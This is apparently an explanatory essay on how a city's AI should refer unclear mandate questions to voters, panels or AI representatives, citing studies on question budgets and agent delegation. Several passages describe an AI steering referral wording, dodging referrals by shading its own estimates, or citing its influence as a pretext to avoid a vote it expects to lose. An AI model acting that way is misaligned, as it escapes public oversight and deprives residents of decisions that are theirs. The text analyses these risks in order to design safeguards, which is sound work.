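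### Whether influence is a reason to ask less

One could conclude from all this that the AI should refer fewer doubts. The argument has four premises:

- The way the AI asks can change the answer.
- The AI's choices about how to ask will tend to favour a particular reading.
- An answer that the AI has steered still binds the city and carries the public's authority.
- Every referral gives the AI another opportunity to steer.

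The evidence on wording and persuasion supports the first premise well. The second is less certain. An AI might have no consistent lean, and its influence would then make the results noisier but not biased. But a single model may handle every referral, so its errors are less likely to cancel out than those of many different officials. The third is true of any binding vote. The fourth holds only as long as the AI controls how the city asks.

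Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also know what the AI would do instead of asking. Under silent discretion, the AI makes the whole choice itself. In the example of the stalls, it would set the share at 80% without persuading anyone. If it had to refer the question with a fallback of 40%, it could get a share of at most 59%, however cleverly it wrote the proposal.

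That reply is weaker when the fallback is bad. With a fallback of 20%, the referral lowers the share only from 80% to 79%, and the AI can now say the public approved it. The reply also does not address disclosed discretion.

Suppose again that a wrong reading loses the city 10 units a year for ten years unless someone corrects it. Under silent discretion nobody notices, and the loss is 100. A steered vote catches 60% of wrong readings, and the rest last the full ten years because everyone regards the matter as settled, so the expected loss is 40. Under disclosed discretion, objections overturn only 30% at once, but the others last four years because the public never endorsed them and critics can reopen the question more easily. The expected loss is 0.7 × 40 = 28.

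With these invented numbers, steering is a reason to prefer disclosed discretion to a vote, but never a reason to prefer silence. The ranking depends on how firmly a vote entrenches a mistake. If the city could reopen referral results after four years too, the steered vote's expected loss would fall to 16. If someone other than the AI posed the question and voters caught 90% of wrong readings, the loss would be 10 even if the vote fully entrenched mistakes. The city should therefore try taking control of referrals away from the AI before reducing their number.

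An AI that cites its influence on the answer as a reason not to ask also deserves some suspicion. It may be sincere, but an agent that expects to lose the vote also has a reason to avoid it, as the simulated child did.

### Who should put the question

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, although they can help people inform themselves and hold leaders to account. For a referral, this suggests that an independent body should write the question, the options and the fallback. The body might be a clerk legally protected from dismissal or a small panel that includes both sides. The Pennsylvania dispute shows that calling the body official isn't enough.

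Having an independent clerk write the question limits the AI's influence more than any other single safeguard, provided that the clerk controls more than the wording. If the clerk only edits the wording of a proposal to rent out 79% of the riverbank, the AI keeps nearly all its power to set the agenda. The clerk must also be able to refer doubts to the public that the AI would rather settle itself, and so needs to see a log of the AI's choices, including those it didn't disclose. The AI will still have some influence over the clerk, because it knows the most about the riverbank and will supply much of the briefing.

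Publishing opposing arguments helps counter one-sided persuasion, but equal space may not give both sides an equal chance. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) argues that arguments against a measure are more effective than arguments for it, because people give more weight to negative information. A balanced booklet could therefore favour "no" on a yes-or-no ballot. Listing A and B as two named options would let both sides use negative arguments.

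The two sides should write their own arguments. If one AI writes both, it may argue better for the reading it favours, and readers will find that hard to detect. A word limit and a fact-check would also help, because making more claims is more persuasive whether or not the claims are true. Labelling the text as AI-written probably won't do much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found such labels didn't make text less persuasive.

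Offering more than two options can reduce the setter's power. If residents can compare 20%, 50% and 79%, a majority prefers 50% to either of the others. This works only if somebody other than the AI can add an option, for instance by collecting signatures, because an AI that picks all three could offer 20%, 78% and 79%.

The counting rule also affects the result. Suppose the ballot lists 80%, 50%, 45% and 20%, and these receive 30, 25, 24 and 21 of every 100 first choices. If the option with the most first choices wins, the city lets 80% of the bank, although 70 of every 100 voters would rather have 50%. This happens because adding the 45% option divided the voters who wanted something in the middle. A rule that uses voters' rankings to compare the options in pairs would choose 50%. Longer lists also take more effort to study, so three or four serious options are probably better than ten.

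Fixed voting dates stop the AI from waiting for a favourable moment only if every doubt it refers must go on the next ballot. Otherwise it can still choose between this November and the following one. Fixed dates also delay decisions, though the city can soften this by letting the traders run a reversible trial in the meantime. They don't address the wording, the options, the fallback or doubts the AI never reports.

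The city could limit the AI's conversations with voters. If the AI has to publish its explanation at least a month before the vote and then stop discussing the question, perhaps three-fifths of its effect would fade by polling day, judging by the month-long follow-up of GPT-4o. But a total ban would deprive residents of a useful source. The city could instead let the AI give short answers during that month from a text that both sides have checked, and keep a public record of what it told people.

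## Asking a sample of citizens or their AI representatives

The city could poll 1,000 residents, seat a randomly chosen panel, or consult AI representatives instead of putting every doubt to its whole electorate. An AI representative is an agent that learns one person's views and speaks or votes for that person. All three methods can cost less than a vote, so the city's AI could ask more often, but it is less clear whether the AI would still be asking the public.

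The final bill for the June 2025 special election in Huntington Beach, which also filled a school-board seat, was 1.43 million dollars, according to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Countywide Election Cost Comparisons*. Adding a second or third question to a scheduled ballot may cost little more. The Alameda County Registrar of Voters (2026) charges a city 5 to 7 dollars per registered voter at a general election, and charges a second share only if the city has five or more measures.

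Suppose a poll costs 30,000 dollars and takes three weeks, while AI representatives, once they exist, cost 1,000 dollars and take a day. If each day of delay costs another 1,000 dollars, the totals are 51,000 and 2,000 dollars, compared with about 354,000 for a question on a scheduled ballot. With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, the ballot question pays for itself if the answer settles about 500 applications at 7,000 dollars each. The poll breaks even at 73 applications and the representatives at three, assuming the representatives are as reliable as the voters. If their $r$ is only 0.82, they break even at 15 applications, and if it is 0.8, their answer is worth nothing.

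### What a sample can tell the city

If a share $x$ of residents holds a view, a random sample of $n$ people will show a share within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n}}$$

of the true one about 95% of the time. For 1,000 people and an evenly split city, this margin of error is 3.1 points. The size of the city hardly matters. A correction for small populations would lower the margin to 2.9 points in a town of 10,000, but in a city of 200,000 it makes no practical difference. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

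In the earlier referral, reading A (tickets allowed) won by 55% to 45%. A random poll of 1,000 citizens would pick the wrong winner less than one time in 1,000. If the city were split 51 to 49, the poll would be wrong about one time in four.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. Suppose 55% of residents would allow tickets, but those who want free entry care more, so 20% of them answer the pollster and only 10% of the others do. The poll will show about 62% for free entry, and a larger sample won't correct this bias.

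A poll also records people's opinions before they have thought about the question. *Democracy as Approximation* (Ovadya, 2024) compares democratic methods by how they use people's attention. A referendum takes a little attention from everyone, while a panel chosen by lottery takes a lot from a few people. The panel's members are paid for their time, but most residents are left out.

The reason to seat a panel is to learn what ordinary residents conclude once they have studied a question. A panel is too small to measure opinion. If 31 residents simply voted on the night market, there would be about a 29% chance that they picked the side only 45% of the city supports.

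| Method | Cost | Delay | Thought | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote | $1.43 million alone, much less on a scheduled ballot | Three months or more | Minutes from each voter | Binds the city |
| Poll of 1,000 | $30,000 (assumed) | Three weeks (assumed) | Minutes, often unprepared | None |
| Citizens' panel | €90,000 a year in one Belgian region | Weeks if already sitting, otherwise months | Days from each member | Usually advisory |
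| AI representatives | $1,000 per question (assumed), plus setting them up | A day (assumed) | Mostly the agents' | None unless the city grants it |

### A rotating panel in Belgium

The Belgian region is Ostbelgien, the country's German-speaking community, which has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament. In 2019 the parliament set up a permanent system of citizen panels, which *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes. A council of 24 citizens chooses the topics. Members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. For each topic the council convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot and balanced by age, gender, residence and social background. New council members come from past assemblies.

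The budget for 2019 was 90,000 euros, a little over one euro per inhabitant. Members received 64 euros for a meeting of under four hours and twice that for a longer one. More recently, The Spokesman-Review reported that organisers send about 1,500 letters a year and choose about 30 people, who meet on Saturdays for two months or longer. If that means eight Saturdays of six hours, an assembly takes 1,440 hours of residents' time, compared with 10,000 for a vote by the whole city.

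Rotation also keeps fatigue from building up. In the earlier example, the share of answers that merely echoed the AI was $N/100$ after $N$ questions a year, and the best number of questions was 40. If four panels divide the questions equally and each tires only from its own, the echoed share falls to $N/400$. The net value for the year becomes

$$N\left[10\left(1-\frac{N}{400}\right)-2\right] = 8N-\frac{N^2}{40},$$

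which is highest at 160 questions, four times as many as before. This assumes that a panel's answers are as reliable as the city's.

In practice, the staff may become overloaded before the citizens do. Ostbelgien planned one to three assemblies a year, but the parliament cut the number to about one because following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much work for the staff and the council, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025). Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* adds that a topic can take close to two years from start to finish.

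The riverbank AI would do better with a panel that is already in place when a doubt comes up. According to OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, Toronto's Planning Review Panel began in 2015 with 28 randomly selected residents, who advised the city's planners at sixteen day-long meetings over two years. On that schedule, a question about tickets would wait an average of about three weeks for the next meeting.

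Successive panels may disagree. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that in 2022 an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and a later group argued for the total ban that took effect in 2025. If two panels of 31 voted on the night market without discussing it, they would reach opposite results about 41% of the time. Ostbelgien's assemblies must aim for consensus and, if they can't reach it, need a four-fifths majority. The city could copy that rule and send a question to the ballot whenever its panel falls short of four-fifths.

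A panel's authority is limited too. Ostbelgien's parliament must discuss the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any, but it doesn't have to follow them. In April 2020, seven months after the council first met, only half the population knew the system existed. A resident who has never heard of the riverbank panel is unlikely to accept that it spoke for the city.

### Agents that interview people and argue for them

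*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of AI representatives in group discussions. Each agent first interviews a person about the topic, then represents that person in a written discussion with other agents. The agents use aliases, and each sends one message per round. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

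The team first had a language model play people with invented life stories. In 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The team therefore switched to a task that made conflict unavoidable, dividing a budget among four priorities, such as four ways to protect privacy from AI.

They started 6,000 of these discussions and completed 5,947, after some models refused to discuss biological research. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the percentage-point differences between the two budgets. If a person wants 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group settles on 25% for each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

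Agents had more influence when the person they represented told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the person's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than giving them accurately. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

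A second experiment with 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how much these instructions matter. Final budgets scored 75.0 on average for people whose agents took part and 68.8 for people whose agents were in other groups, so having a representative added about 6 points. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having a representative. If the riverbank traders learn this and the walkers don't, the traders will get more of what they want without having more supporters or better reasons. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested this.

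### What 746 people thought of it

The team then had 746 people in the United States try, in random order, three ways of dividing such a budget. In one, direct discussion, the person debated with four agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and debated in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four mock ones.

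Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, direct discussion averaged 7.6, representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness could be due to chance.

The 68% figure depends on how the researchers measured satisfaction. It matches the questionnaire people completed after each process. On the ten-point scale, representatives closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or about 53%. In the ratings people gave during a process, representatives closed about 40% of the gap.

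Direct discussion is also a weaker comparison than its name suggests, because the other debaters were AI agents. Asked to compare representatives with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried, participants split evenly. The budgets weren't binding either, and people might care more about speaking for themselves if the result decided whether they had to pay to enter the riverbank.

Participants generally said that their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that theirs "was steamrolled". Those with less cooperative agents were happier with how they were represented. This could start an arms race, since less cooperative agents also pull the result towards their own users. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system.

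Sending an agent to debate in their place may also change what people learn. Participants moved an average of 15.4 points of their own budgets after a direct discussion and 13.9 after their agent debated for them. The difference is small, but the interview required them to think about the topic, which everyday use of an agent may not.

### When users stop paying attention

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. The user sets how often the agent should join new discussions. The agent then picks discussions, writes opinions in the user's name and ranks proposed statements, and a voting rule selects the winning statement. Users may be unaware of most of the discussions their agent joins.

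Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to one recent action. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. Correcting an agent's memory does not change its earlier opinions.

The agents' opinions also resembled one another. Low and colleagues measured how similar the texts in a discussion were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and similar wording doesn't prove that an agent misrepresented anyone. Some users ran agents on their own systems, presumably with a wider range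 of models, and those agents' opinions were just as similar (0.747), so using several companies' models may not solve the problem.

Asking more agents doesn't correct errors they all share. Suppose 55% of residents want free entry, but a bias common to all the models moves a net 8% of the city's agents from free entry to tickets, leaving only 47% in favor of free entry. A vote of all the agents would then always choose tickets, even though a random poll of 1,000 residents would almost always show that the majority wants free entry.

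Residents may not notice when an AI agent misrepresents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped design agents to represent them on household energy. Each person corrected a description of themselves, compared the agent's answers to three questions with their own, and refined the description where the answers differed. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

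Fell then put new questions to the people and their agents separately. The match between their answers ranged from good to poor. Compared with the people, the agents were more alike, more decisive, and more likely to cite abstract principles. On a plan to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, every agent that took the opposite side from its person supported the plan. Participants hadn't seen these results when they rated their agents.

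Fell argues that helping to build an agent may make people trust it too much, because they watch it improve, feel some ownership of it, and may take general statements to be about them personally. Some participants in Fell's study adopted the agent's answer because it sounded better than their own. The study had no comparison group that received ready-made agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. People's answers to unfamiliar questions also vary from day to day, which explains some of the mismatch. Still, the study weakens the reassurance from Anthis and colleagues' participants, who also judged their agents' accuracy for themselves.

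### Whether consulting representatives counts as a referral

Representatives might still predict a vote well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that adding artificial delegates for absent voters gives results in line with full turnout. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, similarly judge a representative by the group's outcome, which should be as good for the participants, on average, as if the person represented had taken part.

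An agent can meet this standard without its user learning that there was a decision. That may be enough if the city wants evidence of what voters originally meant by "open". An agent's interview with a resident from the week of the original vote could even be better evidence of that than a ballot two years later. But it isn't enough for a new decision, because the argument from authority depends on the public making the choice itself.

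A user takes part in a referral if their agent asks them "tickets or free entry?" and passes on the answer. If the agent instead works out the answer from an old interview, it is forecasting the user's opinion, and 60,000 such forecasts are not a vote. HABERMOLT's agents can do either, but most of the opinions that Low and colleagues compared were forecasts.

City councillors can decide without asking each voter because voters choose them for that purpose and can question and replace them. A city could vote to give AI representatives a similar power over small doubts, which would give their decisions some authority. That authority would be delegated, so the AI should announce that residents' representatives chose A, not that the public did. A citizens' panel falls in between, because its members do decide, but only for themselves unless the city has given them a wider power.

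The case for delegating is weaker if one company supplies both the riverbank AI and the AI representatives. Both may interpret "open" the same way for reasons unrelated to the residents, and their agreement would look like public support.

Few people currently seem to want an AI to decide for them. In an online survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7% wanted to decide themselves after an AI helped them understand the issues. Only 9.5% would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place, though 26.6% would let one represent their arguments. 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, so they don't represent any city's electorate. Some people also come to like AI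 representatives after trying them, judging by the score of 6.9 out of 10 in Anthis and colleagues' study.

Online organisations may test this sooner than cities. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed personal AI agents that would vote on behalf of members who rarely vote, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore, which promotes a rival voting system, agrees that low turnout is a problem but wants people to cast the votes themselves.

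### Representatives that flag doubts for a human vote

A mixed scheme would use AI representatives to identify the ambiguities that people should settle. The riverbank AI would send each ambiguity to residents' representatives, which would estimate how their users would answer, how much a mistake would bother them, and whether they would want a say. If the representatives disagreed, or many of them predicted that their users would feel strongly, the question would go to a panel or onto the ballot. Otherwise the AI would act on its own interpretation and disclose it.

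This would give the city a second estimate of the stakes, in addition to the riverbank AI's. But agents may flag too few doubts. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test with 156 invented scenarios, every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when only judging whether someone should ask. The city could therefore have agents judge, as a separate task, whether a doubt deserves a vote, before they take any part in resolving it. Results also shifted with the wording of the question, so the clerk should write the instructions for flagging.

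Shared blind spots are harder to fix, because if every agent misses a doubt, nobody flags it. A panel of residents could check a random sample of the doubts that no agent flagged. Suppose there are 90 such doubts in a year and nine deserved a vote. If the panel examines 20, it has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. With eight meetings a year, the panel would examine two or three cases at each. The city could also poll a random sample of residents on a few questions and compare their answers with those of their agents.

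Agents could more simply, and probably more usefully, tell their users what the AI is about to do. In the CIP survey, 77.2% said they would be more likely to join in if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what a community decision would mean for their household. People often overstate such intentions, but even a modest response would make silence more informative. In the earlier example, where a wrong reading had only a 10% chance of drawing objections, silence raised the AI's confidence from 80% to about 82%. If alerts raised that chance to 60%, silence would raise its confidence to about 91%.

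Only people's own objections should count towards the 1,000 that force a vote. If agents could object by themselves, the traders could tell theirs to object to everything, and agents whose users never check on them could either send the city too many referrals or let every reading pass. Residents without an agent would also need a way to hear about the question and object, or the scheme would favour those who already use AI.

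## Setting a referral rule for many questions

Suppose the riverbank AI decides 2,000 applications a year and finds the mandate unclear in one out of five. That makes 400 unclear cases a year, while a city with short ballots has room for about four referrals. The city needs a rule for choosing those four and for handling the other 396.

### Thresholds, budgets and lists

Under a *threshold* rule, the AI refers a doubt whenever the value of asking exceeds a set amount. This puts votes where they do the most good, if the AI estimates $p$ and $L$ accurately, and the city may hold no referrals in a quiet year. But a threshold doesn't limit the total. A year with a flood, a new tram stop and a sudden interest in open-air cinema might produce 15 doubts above the threshold, and an AI that judges each one separately ignores how each question tires voters for the others. The AI can also easily avoid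 asking by slightly lowering its estimate of $L$, and nobody sees the doubts that fall below the threshold.

A fixed *budget* of questions protects voters from overload whatever the AI estimates, but the number of doubts varies from year to year. If serious doubts arise independently at an average of three a year, more than four will arise in about 18% of years, and a budget of four will leave some out. In a quiet year, an AI that treats the budget as a quota will ask trivial questions to fill it. An agent in conversation also has to decide whether to use one of its questions before it knows what will come up later. A city avoids much of this problem because it can collect doubts until the ballot closes and then pick the most valuable ones.

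A *list* names matters that the AI must always refer, such as the felling of mature trees or any lease longer than five years. The AI doesn't have to estimate anything, and anyone can check whether it complied. But the people who write a list can include only what they foresee, and nobody would have put delivery robots on it. A list can also force a vote on a six-year lease for an ice-cream kiosk, while a marina company avoids a vote by asking for four years and eleven months with an option to renew. The list also needs interpreting, for instance to decide whether a fifteen-year-old willow is "mature".

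### The duty to refer in EU law

The European Union has a working referral rule, although it sends doubts to judges. Courts in all member states apply EU law, and any of them may ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what a provision means. A court of last instance, whose decisions nobody can appeal, must ask. In the *CILFIT* judgment of 1982, the Court of Justice recognised three exceptions:

- The question is irrelevant to the outcome of the case.
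- The Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision.
- The correct interpretation is "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt".

The third exception is the hardest to apply, because a court that wants to avoid a referral can always call its own reading obvious. The Court of Justice of the European Union tried to tighten the test in *Consorzio Italian Management*, and summarises the ruling in *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021). The fact that a provision allows several readings is not enough to create a reasonable doubt. But before a national court calls one reading obvious, it must be convinced that the other top courts and the Court of Justice would find it equally obvious. If it learns that courts have disagreed, it must be particularly careful. Even after one referral, a court must ask again if the answer leaves a necessary question open.

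A city could imitate this test by giving the same application to models from several companies. If the models disagree about what "open" means, the AI can't call its own reading obvious. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the models may share a bias.

A court that doesn't refer must also say why. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), known as *Remling*, concerns a Moroccan man's appeal against the refusal of a Dutch residence permit. Dutch law allowed the Council of State, the court of last instance, to dismiss such appeals with a standard paragraph. Its immigration chamber had decided 11,047 cases on the merits in four years, 85% of them with summary reasons, and it argued that explaining every refusal to refer would take too much time. The Court of Justice ruled that the Council must still give specific and concrete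 reasons why an exception to the duty to refer applies, even if neither party asked for a referral. The reasons can be short if the question is irrelevant or the Court of Justice has already answered an identical one. A claim that the reading is obvious generally needs more explanation.

Top courts have since changed their practice. According to the Judicial Network of the European Union's *News@JNEU Issue 13* (2026), the Dutch Council of State announced in April that it would no longer rely on exceptions without saying so. Slovenia's Supreme Court now expects a party who wants a referral to show that a reasonably informed court could read the provision in several ways, and that the answer could change the outcome. A city could ask the same of a company that demands a vote on a rival's permit, since the demand might otherwise be an easy way to delay the permit.

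Even with a duty to refer, national courts send few cases to the EU's Court of Justice. Gaudissart counts 580 new references in 2025 in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, plus 65 that the Court passed to the EU's General Court. The Dutch immigration chamber alone decided more than four times as many cases a year. Italian courts sent 110 references and French courts 17, which suggests that the number of references depends a good deal on each court's caseload and habits. A reference took 16.9 months on average, and 772 were pending at the end of the year.

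A city's voters can answer a question sooner than the Court of Justice can, but the court is a better place to send doubts. Its judges work on references full-time, which is how it closed 561 of them in 2025, and it explains its answers. It also rules only on what the law means and leaves the dispute to the national court, so it avoids a fault of the French *référé législatif*, which drew legislators into private quarrels. An electorate can't deal with hundreds of questions, so a city can't copy the EU's default of referring every doubt outside the exceptions. It could still adopt the EU's duty to give specific reasons for not asking, which takes an AI very little work.

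### Budgets tested on AI agents

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested limits on how many questions eight language models could ask while handling shop orders, flight bookings, phone problems and online purchases. Simulated users began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session with no limit, and the team then allowed them one, two or three.

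Each question added one point to the user's burden score, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A language model assigned the extra points. Two people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and when they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Share of task reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
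|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Task reward overstates how well limits on questions work, because agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points out of 100, compared with 49 for agents with no limit. A limit of one question preserved only half of the gain from asking. Still, questions after the third added about half as much reward per unit of attention as the average question.

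Only a hard limit on the number of questions worked reliably. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by just 16%. Hard limits helped less in a research task where the user held up to 20 hidden clues. There, limits of one to eight questions reduced that demand by about 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points.

The right limit on questions depends on how well a model asks them. On phone problems with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Under the weighting of reward against attention that Zhang and colleagues chose, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A city that replaces its AI should therefore reconsider its limit.

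Because a budget doesn't determine which questions to ask, the team added a review step that checked each one against a record of the user's earlier answers. This cut the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike. Even with the record, it sometimes blocked a necessary question because it mistook an option on a product page for something the shopper wanted. A riverbank AI could make the same mistake by treating the traders' price list as evidence that residents accept tickets.

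Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information rule, which had matched or beaten the alternatives in most of Dong and colleagues' tests. Here it did no better than a model with no limit, scoring 47.4 points to that model's 49.4, and it required slightly more attention.

Dong and colleagues estimated how much an answer would improve the result. The adapted gate instead estimated how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, and let the question through if the rise exceeded about 0.27. On the riverbank, with $r = 0.99$, an answer would raise the AI's chance of being right by 0.14 for the busker's hat (from 0.85) and by 0.04 for the marina lease (from 0.95). Because the adapted gate measures certainty, it ranks the hat above the lease, even though the lease lasts thirty years.

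The gate was also easy to pass: in a check on three models, 82% of the best available questions cleared the threshold. Confirmations and suggestions skipped the gate, and in three of the four domains a rejected question could still reach the user after two revisions. The team later made the gate's rejections binding and gave the gated agent the same budget as the other agents. The gated agent then asked about as often as agents with only a budget, but its questions scored 8.8 points lower for value and its reward was 4.5 points lower. Zhang and colleagues say that these results concern their adaptation and don't evaluate the original method. The results do show how much a threshold's effect depends on the quantity it is applied to.

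### When an answer comes too late

An answer helps less once the AI has acted on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by leaving a detail out of an agent's instructions and supplying it partway through the task. They ran 84 incomplete tasks more than 6,000 times on models from late 2025. The table shows the share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. The percentages in the headings are shares of the steps the agent normally needed.

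| Missing detail | Told at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal lost most of its value if it came after the first tenth of the work. An answer about inputs, such as which data to use, still helped a little at the halfway point. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer, but their code-repair results contradict this, since answers helped even when 90% of the work was done. In a third set of tasks, set in a simulated company, the timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable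 difference. Each group in the rows above had only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Agents left to themselves rarely asked early. Each model ran 100 sessions in the simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Gulati and colleagues explain the loss by *commitment*, the share $C(t)$ of the work done by time $t$ that depends on the missing detail. If that work can't be undone,

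$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr),$$

where $V(t)$ is the value of an answer at time $t$. For the riverbank, take the 500 applications that depend on whether organisers may charge, each with a possible loss of 7,000 dollars. If the city makes a new decision and the AI is 80% sure of the result, an answer at the start is worth 20% of 3.5 million dollars, or 700,000. Once the AI has decided 200 of the applications, the answer is worth at most 420,000. After 250 it is worth 350,000, which is less than the 354,000 that the vote costs.

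The AI should therefore look for doubts as soon as the mandate passes, for example by working through a few hundred invented applications in its first month. Better still, the city could do this before the original vote, when it can redraft unclear wording. Neither exercise would reveal doubts about cases nobody has imagined.

### Ways to need fewer votes

One answer can settle many applications if the AI groups related doubts. About half of the 110 Italian references in 2025 arrived in February, and Gaudissart attributes the year's high total largely to courts asking what counts as a "safe country of origin" for asylum seekers. Separate courts may each have to ask the same question, but a single AI that handles every permit can put one question to the city when concerts, charity runs and the night market raise the same doubt.

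Grouping questions can give the wrong result if voters see differences between them that the AI missed. Suppose 60% of residents would allow charges for concerts and 60% would allow charges for moorings. As few as 20% might allow both, so a combined question could fail even though each part would pass on its own. The clerk should split a question when a substantial group would answer its parts differently, which a poll can reveal.

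**Fixed voting dates** give related doubts time to build up. If the city votes every six months and closes the ballot to new questions four months before each vote, a doubt waits seven months on average, three until the ballot closes and four more until the vote. With one vote a year, the average wait is ten months.

The AI can also treat past answers as precedent. In EU law, a country's top court may cite an earlier Court of Justice ruling that answered an identical question. If the cases differ, it may have to explain why the ruling still settles the point. A city's AI could likewise cite the vote on tickets when it handles the next concert application, and give fuller reasons if it extends that vote to moorings.

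Precedents set by a ballot have to be narrower than those set by a court. Judges give reasons that later judges can apply to new facts, but a vote of 55,000 to 45,000 doesn't show why the majority voted as it did. Some may have wanted livelier evenings and others cheaper upkeep, which would lead to different answers about paid parking. The ballot text should therefore list the kinds of case it covers. An expiry date would stop an old answer from binding residents who have since changed their minds.

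Rewriting an unclear rule can prevent many similar doubts. He et al. tried this on five rules from Claude's constitution that produced especially strong disagreement when one model read them using twelve methods of interpretation. In one version, a small language model proposed ten rewrites at a time and the system kept the one that caused the least disagreement, for up to ten rounds. In another, the team trained the model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. On 5,000 new conversations, average entropy, the measure of disagreement, fell from a range of 0.27 to 0.41 to a range of 0.02 to 0.10.

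For example, changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced entropy from 0.41 to 0.03. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the rewrites the team selected.

However, some of the gain may come from weakening the rules. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the revised version requires only that they not "promote or condone" it. A reply about a spreadsheet clearly satisfies the revised rule but arguably breaks the original, because it doesn't mention torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what the rulemaker intended. They also measured agreement within a single model, so different models may still disagree about the new wording.

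The riverbank AI could suggest replacing "open to all" with "the city may turn nobody away, and nobody may charge for entry". That would be much clearer, but it would also commit the city to reading B, so only the voters can adopt it. Before the vote, the clerk can give the draft and a few hundred past applications to several companies' models and see where their answers still differ. Rewriting won't help with the café terraces, where the organisers needed vague wording to win a majority.

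### Who sets the threshold

The AI shouldn't set its own threshold, because it would be deciding how often anyone can overrule it. The company that supplies it has a similar conflict of interest, and the city council may have one too. A council that likes the AI's readings will want few votes, while one that fears making an unpopular decision may want to leave it to the voters.

Research can inform the choice but can't settle it, because the choice depends on how much people value their attention. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a limit of three suits users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention, and that other users do better without a limit. A city has to decide how serious a mistake it would accept to spare its voters one more question.

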